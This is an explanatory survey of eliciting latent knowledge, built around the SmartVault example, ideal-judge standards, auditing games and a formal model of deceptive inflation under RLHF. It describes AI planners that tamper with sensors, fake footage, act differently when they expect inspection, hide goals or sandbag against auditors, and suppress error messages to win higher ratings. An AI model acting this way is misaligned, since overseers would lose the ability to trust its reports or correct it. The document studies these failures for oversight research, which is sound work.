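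But training could produce a better simulator, which predicts what all the cameras will show and then works out what a human would conclude from the complete set. Christiano doesn't expect this to take much more computing. An AI that understands the vault may notice the hidden cameras, or guess where they are from the owners' past behavior. If it is unsure of a reading, it can guess that too. The labels then don't distinguish this simulator from an honest reporter, and the planner again has a reason to choose plans that fool every camera.

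Maxwell replied that the owners control the AI's data. If all the data predates the second camera and contains nothing about the owners' past actions, the AI is unlikely to plan around that camera. He also proposed training a reporter to trust the second camera above everything else, and then feeding it a fixed recording of a quiet room whenever the planner compares plans. A plan that fooled the second camera would have no advantage, because the recording would never change. But this seems to make the camera useless, because a reporter that trusts the recording above everything else will probably call the room quiet even during a real theft.

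Controlling the data is the better idea, but it gets harder as the AI learns more. Christiano doubts that anyone could teach an AI a lot about human civilization while keeping it ignorant of whole kinds of sensor, such as microphones.

Some contest entries tried to get beyond the available sensors by extrapolating from progressively better judges. Suppose the owners collect verdicts from people with one camera, then two, and so on up to ten, and hope that the reporter extrapolates to the truth. The Alignment Research Center points out that the reporter might instead learn to simulate a slightly better judge, perhaps one with 12 cameras, and miss whatever would fool that judge. The owners could label each verdict with the number of cameras and then ask for the verdict of someone with a million, but the reporter may treat that number as a typo because no such person supplied a verdict.

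Other entries hid parts of the input at random, so that a simulator couldn't always tell whether the human had seen the decisive clue. A simulator could still give its best guess, and could even take into account that the owners kept only answers the human was confident about.

Extra cameras might still work in a real vault, and a hidden one would be worth installing to protect an actual diamond. Christiano says only that the failures are possible, and the Alignment Research Center explains that it is mainly interested in situations where nobody can prevent sensor tampering.

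### Cameras that nobody built

Maxwell's next idea was to ask about sensors that don't exist. The owners would repeatedly place a camera at random, recording its latitude, longitude, height and three angles of orientation each time. A model would learn to predict the footage from those six numbers and the AI's actions. The owners could then ask what a camera would show from any position, without installing one there.

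If a written description replaced the numbers, the owners could also ask about microphones, touch sensors or instruments that nobody knows how to make. At the extreme, they could describe a sensor that measures the probability the AI assigns to the diamond being present. Maxwell wondered whether this only moved the original problem.

A more modest version is to search for a "pivotal" sensor, one whose readings would change the human's verdict. For example, the first camera might show a diamond on the pedestal, while scales at the door would show that a visitor left heavier than he arrived by exactly the diamond's weight. A strange enough sensor might change the verdict by manipulating the human, so Maxwell suggested limiting the search to familiar kinds.

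Christiano's first objection is that the model may not predict what a real camera would have shown. In training, every description it receives refers to a sensor that someone installed. If it can detect that no camera hangs above the pedestal, a request for that camera's footage is evidence that something odd has happened to the data. The model would then naturally predict whatever footage would turn up in such odd circumstances. Forcing it to assume that the camera exists, against strong evidence, could also make its predictions very strange.

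Maxwell thought that training could correct this. A camera could record the room without a microphone, then repeat the same movement after someone had installed one. The model would have to predict the sound in the second recording using only the pictures from the first, and so learn to predict what an absent microphone would have recorded. Christiano answered that the model might instead learn to predict the results of the procedure that produced the training data. The owners used that procedure to estimate the missing readings, so any tampering that made its estimates wrong would also make the model's predictions wrong.

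His other objection applies even if the prediction is perfect. Suppose the AI searches the vault for sensors and tampers with every one it finds. If the owners had installed the extra camera, the AI would have found it and tampered with it too. The correct answer to "What would the camera have shown?" is therefore a picture of a diamond, because the camera's presence would have changed what the AI did.

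### Looking after the event

The owners could also wait until the vault had carried out its plan and then investigate. Another AI might help them design an experiment, such as building an X-ray machine to show that the room is empty. But the instruments that record the result may be compromised too, with no way to repair them from inside the vault. In a more extreme case, tiny machines have replaced everything in the room with imitations. If the inspector breaks an egg, the machines make a cracking sound and produce a yolk.

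One defense is to run the experiments through the sensors and motors that the AI relies on, since disabling those would seem to disable the AI. But the AI may have built other tools, or copies of itself. It could also keep a tampered sensor useful to itself by hiding the real information in the fine detail of a harmless-looking video.

An AI that proposes an experiment could use it to tamper with an untampered vault until the vault looks suspicious. If it could do this to any vault, its experiments would prove nothing. The owners might therefore count the steps each experiment takes, assuming that exposing tampering takes fewer steps than faking it. Christiano imagines that 10N + 100 steps of tampering take N steps to undo. Tampering that took 200 steps can then be undone, and so exposed, in only 10, while making an untampered vault look suspicious takes more than 100. But tampering that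 took 2,100 steps takes 200 to undo, so the most thoroughly corrupted vault would pass the test.

The owners might do better to interrupt a plan partway through. A thief who can make the camera show a diamond could presumably make it show something absurd with nearly the same actions, so a hidden attack might resemble an obvious one. Christiano's counterexample is an AI that first installs a device to cut its own power if it departs from its next 50,000 actions. Any small change to the plan then prevents the tampering, so the owners never see the obvious attack that would have exposed the hidden one. This is far-fetched, but in a chaotic environment an AI might have to prepare so precisely for later steps that changing one action would ruin the rest.

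### The robber who steals only if nobody can find out

Inspecting the room every time might be too expensive, but the owners could still use a hypothetical inspection to define an honest report. A report about the room would be correct if it matched what a human would conclude after investigating. This counterfactual version of the ideal-judge standard requires no spending on cameras or inspectors.

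A robber in an example by Christiano and colleagues poses a problem for this standard, although they use him as a counterexample to a different proposal, which penalizes reporters for depending on the later stages of the predictor's computation. If the robber puts up a false screen that rips an hour later, an honest reporter can answer as soon as the predictor has computed that the diamond is gone. A human simulator can answer only after the predictor has computed whether the rip will show. The penalty should therefore favor honesty.

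A bad reporter can get around this by answering as soon as it can establish either that the diamond will be safe or that the human will believe it is. Suppose the robber first rigs the camera to show a safe diamond whatever happens, makes sure no human will have any clue, and then steals the diamond only if he can do so undetected. Once he has rigged the camera, it may still be unclear whether he will steal the diamond, but it is already clear that nobody will think he has, so the bad reporter stops there and says the diamond is safe.

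Suppose the robber can tell whether anyone is going to inspect the room. Nobody is, so he takes the diamond. If someone had been going to inspect it, he would have stayed away, and the inspector would have found the diamond and truthfully reported it safe. Under the counterfactual standard, "the diamond is safe" is therefore the correct report, even though the diamond is gone.

This differs from an inspector's being fooled by a replica, as a comparison of three vaults makes clear.

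| Vault | Diamond in the actual room, with no inspection | Diamond in the room if someone inspects | What the inspector would say |
|---|---|---|---|
| No thief | Yes | Yes | Safe |
| Thief who leaves a perfect replica | No | No | Safe |
| Thief who steals only if nobody inspects | No | Yes | Safe |

Better instruments might correct the inspector's mistake about the replica, but he makes no mistake in the case of the cautious thief, so better eyesight, equipment or knowledge of physics would not change his answer. A direct translator would honestly report that the diamond is gone, and an owner who applied the standard correctly would have to mark that report wrong.

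The problem in this case comes from treating the result of an inspection that never happens as a description of the uninspected room. The case doesn't count against real inspections, because if someone inspected the vault each day and the robber knew it, the diamond would stay where it was.

A planner could produce the same pattern without a human robber. If guarding the diamond used more power than faking the footage, and the planner had a reason to save power, it might guard the diamond on days when it predicted an inspection and fake the footage on other days. Whether a real system would do this depends on its incentives, but a system that searches for plans that will look good to whoever is watching has an obvious reason to behave differently when it expects an inspection.

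### The conditional fallacy

*The Conditional Fallacy in Contemporary Philosophy* (Shope, 1978) discusses this kind of error in attempts to analyze a statement using a conditional of the form "if this were to happen, that would happen". Such an analysis can go wrong when the event in the "if" part would itself change whether the statement was true. Here the statement is that the diamond is in the room, and the conditional is that a human would have concluded this if he had investigated. The investigation would have kept the diamond there, so the conditional is true even though the diamond is gone.

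One conditional that Shope criticizes is about when a statement is warranted for someone. It would allow the statement that a woman is in pain to be warranted for her even though she is awake, has no such pain and doesn't believe she does. Shope also finds the fallacy in some ideal-observer theories. An example shows why such theories are vulnerable. An idealized version of a person would correctly believe that he was ideal, but the real person would be foolish to adopt that belief.

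In *Finkish Dispositions*, the philosopher David Lewis examines a similar problem about properties such as fragility. In one case, which he takes from C. B. Martin, a machine makes a dead wire live as soon as a conductor touches it. Anyone who tested the wire would correctly find it live, even though it was dead until the test. The robber's room is like the wire, because the test brings about what the tester finds.

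The opposite error is also possible. Lewis imagines a sorcerer who will make a fragile glass unbreakable the instant anyone strikes it. The glass is fragile but would not break if struck. Similarly, a vault might drop its diamond down a steel shaft whenever the door opened. An inspector would find an empty pedestal, so the counterfactual standard would count "gone" as the correct report even while the diamond sat safely in the closed room.

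### Asking about the actual room

The obvious fix is to ask the hypothetical inspector whether the diamond is in the actual room, which nobody inspected, rather than in the room in front of him. This removes the logical fault, since his visit no longer changes the fact he has to report. But he can observe only the room in front of him, so he can't check the answer by looking.

In an invented example, 90 of 100 vaults have no thief, and the other ten have a thief who steals only if nobody inspects. An inspector who visits any of the 100 will find a diamond. If he knows how common these thieves are, he should think there is a 10% chance that the room would have been empty if he hadn't inspected it. Seeing the diamond doesn't change that figure, because he would see it in every vault.

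The inspector needs evidence about what would have happened without him. The robber rigs the camera before he decides whether to steal, so the inspector might find the rigging. Suppose five of the ten thieves leave it behind when they call off the theft. If the inspector finds rigging, he can be nearly certain that the actual diamond is gone. If he finds none, his vault is one of the other 95, five of which have thieves, so the chance that the actual diamond is gone is about 5%. If a thief removes all his equipment, the inspector would have to learn about the thief's intentions in some other way.

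If we gave the inspector the missing evidence, in the form of a complete and accurate record of the actual room, he would give the right answer, provided he understood the record. But the owners wanted a standard because they had no such record. An honest report does match the conclusion of someone who has already seen what happened, but knowing this gives the owners very little help in finding out what that conclusion is.

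### An inspector who leaves no trace

We could instead imagine an inspector whose presence doesn't affect what the robber does, so the inspector sees the actual room as it would have been without him. The robber goes ahead with the theft, and the inspector finds an empty pedestal.

This inspector has to be undetectable well before he reaches the door, because a good robber might notice the order for the inspection or predict it from the owners' habits. Lewis discusses a similar difficulty with a glass that can somehow detect a blow before it lands. He considers the reply that we should hold the past fixed and suppose that the blow arrives without whatever would normally have led up to it. For the vault, if the robber took the diamond at two o'clock, we suppose that an inspector appears at three and everything before then is unchanged, so the diamond is already gone and the robber has had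 no warning.

Even with the past held fixed, a machine under the pedestal might return the diamond as the door opens for the inspector. Lewis's revised analysis of fragility suggests how to exclude this. He asks what would happen if someone struck the glass and it also kept, for long enough, the internal property that makes it fragile. Similarly, we can ask what an inspector would find if he looked and the contents of the room stayed as they were. Lewis argues that we may suppose both things together even if striking the glass would in fact change it. His analysis of dispositions is disputed, and *Minkish dispositions*, a later paper, argues that cases of this kind refute it too, but the vault example relies only on the narrower idea of holding the room's contents fixed while someone looks.

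Even so, looking may not be enough. If the thief has left a replica that appears perfect from every angle, the inspector has to weigh it, scratch it or X-ray it, all of which physically affect it. The tiny machines are harder to detect, because they can respond to any test with the result he expects. To expose them, he would need the results of a test that nothing in the room could respond to.

Maxwell suggested a question that comes close to this for ordinary sight. Asking "What would a camera here see?" can lead the AI to imagine a camera that someone might find and disable. He proposed asking instead what image the light passing through a certain point would form if it fell on a certain plane. The light is already in the room, so the question doesn't require anyone to have installed anything. A correct answer would reveal an empty pedestal behind a photograph, but it wouldn't distinguish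 a good replica from a diamond. The wording also doesn't ensure a correct answer, since the owners can check such answers only where they have had a real camera that nobody has tampered with.

To cover the replica and the machines as well, the inspector would need to know what the objects in the room are made of and where they are, without relying on any signal the thief controls. No camera or visitor can supply that information. But the vault's AI may already contain some of it, if the predictor has kept track of the diamond in order to forecast the footage.

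## A judge who can examine the AI itself

The most ambitious idealization gives the judge the predictor's entire computation and as much time as he needs to think about it. If the predictor has kept track of the diamond, the evidence is somewhere in that computation. Abram Demski's *ELK Thought Dump*, a set of notes connecting ELK with philosophical ideas about meaning and knowledge, uses this judge to define a good reporter.

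### Conditioning on everything the predictor did

Under Demski's proposal 2.2, the reporter answers a question X by computing

Answer(X) = H(X | T)

X is a statement people already understand, such as "the diamond is in the room". T is the predictor's full execution trace, which records every step it took to make its forecast and the observations it started from. H is the probability distribution that results from perfect inference in the human world model, and the vertical bar means "given". So the answer is the probability that someone who reasoned perfectly from human beliefs would assign to X after learning T.

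With only the footage, a perfect reasoner had to give each of the 110 plans that looked safe, 100 of them fakes, a 91% chance of losing the diamond. Suppose that he can now look inside the predictor and finds a number that he expects to be high for 99% of the fakes and only 1% of the genuine plans. Among the plans where it is low, he expects one fake and 9.9 genuine plans:

P(fake | the number is low) = 1 / (1 + 9.9) ≈ 9%

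The risk falls from 91% to 9% even though the footage stays the same. A reporter that copied this judge would also have to read the predictor's internal state, which a reporter that copies a weaker judge doesn't have to do.

The result depends on the 99%, which comes from the judge's beliefs about how such predictors work. Demski cares about this kind of figure because of the philosopher Robert Nozick's account of knowledge, in which a person knows something if it is true, she believes it, she would not believe it if it were false, and she would believe it if it were true. Demski interprets "would" in terms of conditional probability. He imagines a predictor that sees someone push the first domino in a row and knows that nothing will interfere. It should count as knowing that the last domino will fall. But if someone reached in and held up the last domino, the predictor would still expect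 it to fall, so it would fail a test of knowledge based on interventions. Demski therefore asks how strongly the truth of X correlates with the reporter saying X. He thinks a high correlation is all we need to trust a report, as long as it lasts after training.

This also avoids the problem of the thief who steals only if nobody inspects the room, because the judge estimates what is in the actual room without having to imagine a visit to it.

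### A reporter that nobody could trust

Demski calls his proposal a bit absurd, because it amounts to asking very capable humans to look at the predictor and see what they can figure out. If people knew how to do that, they would do it. But he also argues that no reporter could be better.

Suppose someone builds a rival reporter that people would expect to do better than the judge if they thought about it for as long as they liked. The judge has already done all that thinking and can work out from the trace what the rival would say, so his answer takes the rival's advice into account. If the rival still does better in practice, no amount of human reasoning could have explained why. From the human point of view it is just "getting lucky", and Demski concludes that we could never rationally trust it.

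Squared error, a common way to score probabilities, shows why this works. Let X be 1 if the diamond is in the room and 0 if it is not. Let h be the judge's probability, H(X | T), and r the probability that the rival computes from the same trace. If E is an average taken using the human's own probabilities, then

E[(X − r)²] = E[(X − h)²] + E[(r − h)²]

The rival's expected error equals the judge's plus a term that cannot be negative. If the judge gives the diamond a 91% chance of being safe and the rival gives it 50%, the human should expect the rival's squared error to exceed the judge's by 0.41², or about 0.17.

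But the averages in this equation use the human's probabilities, which may not match what happens in real vaults. Suppose the judge gives 100 plans a 91% chance of being safe, and only 40 of them are. A rival that gave each plan 40% would have an average squared error of 0.24, compared with 0.50 for the judge. People who consulted the judge would have expected the judge to have the lower error, and would have rejected the better reporter.

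If the owners later opened the 100 vaults, they would see that the rival had done better and could reasonably start to trust it. The judge would also change his mind if somebody told him the results, provided he had left some chance that the rival was reliable. So "never" is too strong, because trust can come from new evidence as well as from long thought. But this kind of record covers only vaults where opening the door reveals the truth, so it is much weaker evidence of how the rival would handle a replica that nobody can tell from a diamond.

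### When the right hypothesis is missing

Demski acknowledges that his argument would do little to reassure anyone who distrusts human reasoning. He would much rather find and apply a correct theory of how to extract latent knowledge. But he thinks such a theory would vindicate the judge, because people could come to trust the theory only through their own reasoning. ARC is now doing work that might contribute to such a theory. According to one of its researchers, ARC hopes to detect structure as training adds it to a model, and to use that structure to estimate quantities such as the probability of a catastrophic failure. A good estimate would be valuable, but it would not by itself identify which part of the model represents a diamond.

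More thinking cannot help a judge who has ruled out the truth from the start. Suppose a number inside the predictor tracks the transistor attack. If the judge began by giving this explanation one chance in a million, and three independent findings each favored it by a factor of 1,000, he would end up with odds of about 1,000 to one in its favor. If he began by giving it no chance, it would still have no chance after a million such findings. He would settle on the best explanation he did have, perhaps that the number tracks room temperature, and might become almost certain of it.

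Demski is wary of assuming that the truth is among the hypotheses, an assumption called realizability. To interpret a predictor with unfamiliar concepts, the judge would need beliefs that cover other ways the world might be built and, for each of them, the probability that the diamond is in the room. Demski admits that someone would therefore have to solve a problem of translating between world models before this judge could translate anything. Christiano and colleagues hope that people would recognize the right correspondence when they saw it, but this judge could do so only if his beliefs gave it some chance of being right.

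Real people have an advantage over the idealized judge because they can invent hypotheses they had never considered, as a physicist might when faced with a baffling result. Perfect inference from a fixed set of beliefs only redistributes probability among the hypotheses already there. We could let H include whatever people would eventually think of, but then we would have to specify the process of discovery, and AI-assisted science has already shown how hard it is to choose one that keeps the concept of a diamond.

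The judge may also know more than a reporter needs to, because someone who reasons perfectly could work out consequences of a plan that the predictor never computed. He wouldn't even need the trace if he had the predictor's parameters and inputs, because he could work out every step himself. Demski thinks a judge with more limited inference would be enough and might be practical, but he is unsure how to specify the amount of inference that yields a correct translation without adding knowledge.

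### Two readings that agree on every training case

Dropping the judge and training a reporter only to translate would still not ensure a true report. Every answer would have to come from a fixed dictionary that links words such as "diamond" to parts of the predictor, and the reporter could not alter an answer to please anyone. But many different dictionaries can make all of the teacher's answers true.

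This problem has a general form in logic. Kurt Gödel's completeness theorem implies that any consistent set of first-order sentences has an interpretation that makes them all true, but it need not be the one the speaker intended. A large predictor contains a lot of material for building unintended interpretations. When people translate between two human languages, speakers of both can object to a bad translation, but here corrections come only from the human side.

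In the simplest example, two units inside the predictor can each be on or off. Unit A happens to track whether the diamond is on the pedestal, and unit B tracks whether the camera's picture shows a diamond. The overseers see only two numbers and don't know what either one tracks.

| Case | Unit A | Unit B | Teacher's answer to "Is the diamond in the room?" | Reading that uses A | Reading that uses B |
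|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet night (training) | On | On | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Plain theft (training) | Off | Off | No | No | No |
| Theft behind a photograph (after training) | Off | On | None | No | Yes |

Two more readings fit the training cases just as well, one in which the answer is yes if both units are on and one in which it is yes if either is. The number of readings grows very quickly with the number of units. Ten units have 1,024 combinations. If the teacher has labeled 1,000 of them, any pattern of answers to the remaining 24 fits the labels, which leaves 2²⁴ readings, or about 16.8 million.

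A preference for simple readings would eliminate most of these, since they are arbitrary scrambles, but it would not separate A from B, which are equally simple. A trusted operator could rule out B by staging a theft behind a photograph and labeling it correctly. But there may also be a unit C that agrees with A on every trick people know about and stays on during the transistor attack. If the overseers mislabel even one successful attack of that kind as safe, C will fit the labels better than A.

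Besides fitting labels, Demski's judge can examine what each unit depends on and what depends on it. If the predictor also forecasts the reading of a scale under the pedestal, and changing A alters that forecast while changing B does not, then A probably has something to do with an object on the pedestal. But structure alone may not be enough to identify what a unit represents, just as an unlabeled diagram of planets orbiting the Sun could pass for an old-fashioned picture of an atom. Knowing which training data first gave rise to a unit would help, and Demski wants the judge's model to cover the details of how the predictor was trained.

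*ELK Thought Dump* made an earlier proposal to build this kind of check into training. Besides answering questions, the reporter must be able to modify the predictor so that the predictor reasons as if something had been different, for example as if someone had left the vault door open. The reporter then answers other questions without being told about the change, and the overseers compare its answers with what they would expect. A plain human simulator fails because it never looks at the predictor. But Demski found that a bad reporter could pass by writing a note about the change in one part of the predictor, reading it back later, and simulating a human who knew about the open door. He points out that this reporter would look suspicious because it would consult the same place for every question. A judge with unlimited time would surely notice that, but an automatic score that checks only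 the answers would miss it.

Even the right dictionary gives only the predictor's view of the room. The judge's answer, H(X | T), is his own probability that the diamond is there. If he knows that the predictor underestimates a certain gang of thieves, he may say that the diamond is probably gone when the predictor's estimate is that it is still safely on the pedestal. An owner might be glad of the correction, but under the ideal-judge standard, a reporter that faithfully translated the predictor's mistake would be wrong. "What the AI knows" can therefore differ from "what the best-informed human would conclude" even when nobody has deceived anyone.

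### Auditors who look inside real models

Researchers cannot test a judge with unlimited time, but they have tested people and AI agents who investigate language models. In an auditing game, one group gives a model a hidden property and another group tries to find out what it is. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes a game that Anthropic researchers ran in 2025. The model's hidden objective was a form of reward hacking, which means getting a high score in training by unintended means. Three of the four human teams found it.

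That result is encouraging, but it comes from a single model. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in which some models hid their abilities. Human auditors with the models' weights classified only one of five models correctly, and two of five when they could also train the models. Auditors have done better with models that don't conceal anything. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports that a human working with an AI auditor identified three openly disloyal models and did not flag either of two harmless ones.

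Human teams are slow, and they can't repeat an audit once they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes AI agents that uncovered a model's hidden goal without human help. Sheshadri and colleagues then used such an agent to compare auditing tools on a much larger scale. They trained 56 models to have one of 14 hidden behaviors each, such as flattering users or favoring Russia's interests, and not to confess to it. The agent questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behavior, and it succeeded if any guess was right.

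The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat alone. Its best tool raised the rate to 58.0% without using the model's internals. With this tool, a second AI wrote many varied openings for the model to continue as plain text. Tools that used the model's internals did worse. They raised the average from 40.2% to 46.9% on one relatively easy group of models, but lowered it by three or four percentage points on models with the strongest training against confessing. One of these tools, which alters the model's internal activity to push it towards honesty, cut the overall success rate to 22.3%. This was partly because the altered models often confessed to faults they didn't have, which led the agent to pursue false leads.

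Demski's judge could never have this problem. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) proves that the best possible predictor of a model's behavior never loses accuracy by also seeing a tool's output, since it can ignore whatever is useless. Real auditors may not know what to ignore, and they can also fail to understand a useful clue. In one of the tests by Sheshadri and colleagues, the target model faked solutions to programming problems by writing in the expected test results. A tool correctly picked out internal features related to the format of such problems, but the agents kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

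Zhong and colleagues studied when examining a model's internals reveals something that questioning it cannot. They trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions using a hidden rule that depended on one to four of ten listed facts. Some models learned to explain their rule truthfully, some learned no explanation, and some learned to confidently cite the wrong facts. An AI auditor saw ten decisions and had to predict the other 90. When the explanations were truthful, asking for them worked at least as well as any internal tool. When they were missing or false, tools based on gradients, which measure how much the output would change if each part of the input changed slightly, improved accuracy by three to five percentage points. Several other well-known methods did not reliably help.

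Zhong and colleagues suggest that gradients show which facts drive a model's decision, while the other tools mostly show which facts the model represents. This matters for the SmartVault because a predictor may represent the diamond in several places and use only some of them for its forecast. Finding something inside the predictor that looks like a diamond therefore doesn't show that the forecast depends on it. The models tested were tiny and their rules simple, so a method that fails on them seems unlikely to work on a powerful predictor.

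*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent tool, whose output is close to what a reporter is supposed to provide. One copy of a language model turns a set of the model's internal numbers into a paragraph of text, and another copy tries to rebuild the numbers from that text. Both copies are trained to make the rebuilt numbers closer to the originals. AI auditors with this tool investigated the model from Anthropic's 2025 game and found the source of its misbehavior more effectively than auditors without it. They could succeed without the training data that had taught the model to misbehave, which earlier agents had needed.

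But the second copy could rebuild the numbers from a private code just as well as from a true description, because the basic objective doesn't require the text to be readable or to relate to what the numbers represent. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues keep the text readable by first training both copies on ordinary summaries and then adding a penalty to the objective. The descriptions still contain invented details. For example, a description of a passage about a dynasty might name a king whom the passage never mentions. Intervention experiments do support some descriptions. When one suggested that the model planned to end a rhyme with "rabbit", the researchers changed the word to "mouse", converted the edit back into numbers and added them to the model. The rhyme changed as intended about half the time.

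All of these tests use planted properties, and results may differ for properties that arise on their own. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) says it is unclear whether the measured benefits carry over. The benefits vary considerably even among planted properties. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), three internal tools helped an auditor find planted racial biases, but one made planted age biases harder to find.

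Planting a property also gives the researchers a known answer to check their results against. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had no known answer when they used their tool to look for signs that a model privately suspected it was being tested, because nobody can observe what the model believed. They checked instead that the signs appeared more often in tests than in ordinary use, and less often when they made the tests more realistic. Overseers of the SmartVault could similarly stage thefts and see which units respond, though no theft they knew how to stage would distinguish A from C.

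## Judges who see only part of what happened: a formal model and experiments

Developers train many AI systems with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare examples of the AI's behavior, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and further training pushes the AI towards behavior that the reward model scores highly. These people often see only part of what happened, like someone watching the SmartVault's camera. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) worked out mathematically what RLHF produces in that case.

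### Ratings based on beliefs

In their model, the world passes through a sequence of states, s. Each state has a reward, and the rewards add up to the sequence's true value, G(s). The judge never sees the states. He sees observations, o, and forms a belief B(s | o), which is the probability he gives to each sequence after seeing them. He then rates what he saw by its expected value:

Rating(o) = Σ B(s | o) × G(s)

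where the sum runs over all possible sequences. When he compares two sets of observations, he usually prefers the one with the higher rating, and he does so more reliably the larger the gap. Real people are less consistent than this, so Lang and colleagues expect the problems in practice to be at least as bad. His beliefs can be careless or the result of perfect inference, and the main results hold either way.

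Ordinary RLHF treats the judge's choices as if he had seen everything. If the observations depend only on the states, and there are enough comparisons, RLHF favors the policy (the AI's rule for choosing actions) with the highest average rating, regardless of that policy's true value.

In one of their examples, an AI installs software while the judge reads a log. Installing a graphics driver earns 1 point. The AI can then try to install a second package, which earns another 10 points if it works and loses 5 if it fails. It can also suppress error messages. If it does, a failed installation leaves the same log as stopping after the driver. The judge dislikes hidden failures, so they lose 6 points instead of 5.

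Suppose the second installation works half the time. When the log has no record of it, the judge thinks the AI is equally likely to have stopped early or hidden a failure. He therefore rates that log at −2, halfway between 1 and −5, whereas he rates an open failure at −4.

| Policy | True average value | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Stop after the driver | 1 | −2 |
| Try the second package openly | 3.5 | 3.5 |
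| Try it and suppress any errors | 3 | 4.5 |

The best policy is to try the installation openly, but RLHF will teach the AI to suppress the errors.

### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Lang and colleagues call this failure deceptive inflation. They measure how much the judge overestimates each sequence, counting zero when he doesn't, and measure his underestimates the same way. A policy shows deceptive inflation relative to a reference policy if it raises both the judge's average overestimate and his average rating. In the example, he overestimates each hidden failure by 3 points and half the attempts fail, so his average overestimate is 1.5, compared with zero under the open policy.

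The other failure is overjustification, in which a policy reduces the judge's average underestimate compared with the reference policy but also has a lower true value. Lang and colleagues compare it to a PhD student who meets her advisor for an hour a week and spends the whole hour on the details of last week's work. The advisor learns more about what she did, but they have no time left to discuss what to do next. Neither definition requires the AI to intend anything.

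They prove that if RLHF selects a policy worse than the best one, that policy must show at least one of these failures relative to the best. A policy's average rating minus its true average value equals the judge's average overestimate minus the judge's average underestimate. The chosen policy has a higher rating and a lower true value than the best one, so this difference is larger for it. The judge must therefore overestimate the chosen policy more, underestimate it less, or both.

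A more suspicious judge would fix the example above but can create a different problem. If he thinks there is more than a five in six chance that a silent log hides a failure, RLHF will favor the open installation. But if the second installation works only 10% of the time, the AI should stop after the driver, for a true value of 1. A judge who is 90% sure that silence means a hidden failure rates stopping at −4.4 and an open attempt at −2.5 on average. RLHF then trains the AI to make an attempt that will probably fail, just to show that it isn't hiding anything, which lowers the true value by 3.5 points on average.

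Making the judge less suspicious doesn't solve the problem, because when his suspicion is below five in six, RLHF again produces a policy that suppresses errors. When the chance of success is above zero but below one in three, no level of suspicion leads RLHF to produce a policy that stops. This is because an attempt with suppressed errors leaves either the same log as stopping or a log that reports a success, so on average it always looks better to the judge than stopping.

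Lang and colleagues also give a counterexample showing that the judge cannot always avoid such failures by rating more cleverly. In a version set in the vault, one plan visibly loses the diamond, another loses it behind a perfect fake, and a third guards it but has a small chance of visibly losing it. The judge can choose any ratings that depend only on the footage. If he prefers footage that shows a diamond, the fake wins because it shows one every time. If he prefers footage of an empty pedestal, the plan that visibly loses the diamond wins. If he rates them equally, RLHF does not favor any plan. No way of rating the footage singles out the plan that guards the diamond, even if the judge is idealized.

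### A judge who knows the AI's policy

The model includes one judge whom the AI cannot fool on average. He knows exactly what policy the AI follows and how the world responds to its actions, and he reasons perfectly from this. Lang and colleagues prove that his average rating of a policy equals the policy's true average value. He could even calculate that value without observing anything.

This doesn't contradict the example of the three plans, because this judge can rate the same footage differently depending on which policy produced it. If he knows that the AI always chooses the fake, he gives the picture of a diamond no credit. But he would have to know in full what even an incomprehensible plan would do, and then he would have little need for a camera. Lang and colleagues call these assumptions unrealistic and don't rely on them for any of their other results.

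Even then, the guarantee applies only to his average rating. In the earlier example, 110 plans looked safe on camera, but only ten of them protected the diamond. Suppose a safe diamond is worth 110 points, a lost one is worth nothing, and the AI picks one of the 110 plans at random. A judge who knows this, but can't tell which plan the AI picked, rates the footage at 10 points every time. His average is right, but he overrates each plan that loses the diamond by 10 points and underrates each plan that protects it by 100.

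### Values that comparisons cannot reveal

The AI's designers might do better if they took the judge's beliefs into account. They would no longer read a high rating of a silent log as praise for hidden failures, because they would know he thought the AI had probably stopped early. Lang and colleagues work out how much the designers could then learn from his comparisons about what he values.

Some differences in value never affect his choices. Suppose that we change the value of each sequence by an amount G′(s), and that these changes cancel out in his expectations:

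Σ B(s | o) × G′(s) = 0 for every possible observation o

His ratings stay the same, so he makes the same choices, and more comparisons would never show the designers which values are his. It must also be possible to produce the changes by changing the rewards of individual states. Lang and colleagues call the set of such changes the ambiguity. The designers also can't detect a constant added to every value, but this is harmless because it doesn't affect which policy is best.

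Two sequences in the software example show how this can go wrong. In one, the AI installs both packages openly and succeeds. In the other, it suppresses error messages and also succeeds. The logs are identical because there was no error to suppress. Suppose the judge gives each sequence a 50% chance when he sees this log.

| Possible values | Success in the open | Success with errors suppressed | Rating of the shared log |
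|---|---|---|---|
| The judge's real values | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| An alternative that fits his choices | 1 | 21 | 11 |
| Another that fits his choices | 21 | 1 | 11 |

If the designers' system settled on the second row, and half of all attempts succeeded, suppressing errors would seem to be worth 8 points on average, while an open attempt would seem to be worth −1.5. The AI would again learn to hide its failures, even though the designers had described the judge's beliefs correctly.

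Other observations can sometimes resolve the ambiguity. In a second example by Lang and colleagues, a silent log means the AI either stopped early or quietly succeeded. The value of stopping early can be worked out from the values of the individual states in other logs. If stopping early is worth 1 point, and a judge who gives each explanation a 50% chance rates the silent log at 3.5, then quiet success must be worth 6.

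Lang and colleagues tested the correction with simulated judges in four versions of these two examples. Ordinary RLHF didn't find the best policy in any of them. The corrected method found it in three and failed in one where ambiguity remained. Some ambiguity also remained in one of the three successes, which they attribute to luck. They prove that when there is no ambiguity, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values. When there is ambiguity, some of the values that fit the judge's choices can lead to policies even worse than those from ordinary RLHF.

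These results cover only what designers can learn from comparisons. The vault's owners could tell the designers that they would rather have the diamond than a picture of it, but they would still need a way to find out which plans keep the diamond.

### From whole histories to features

The model requires a probability for every possible sequence of states, which is far more than anyone reading a log has in mind. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) replaces these probabilities with beliefs about features, the higher-level properties that people care about.

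Their opening example comes from an early experiment with a simulated robot hand. Evaluators watching a video sometimes thought the hand was grasping a ball when it was only in front of the ball, and gave it positive feedback. If designers knew what the evaluators believed, they could treat this feedback as approval of grasping and reward the robot for grasping.

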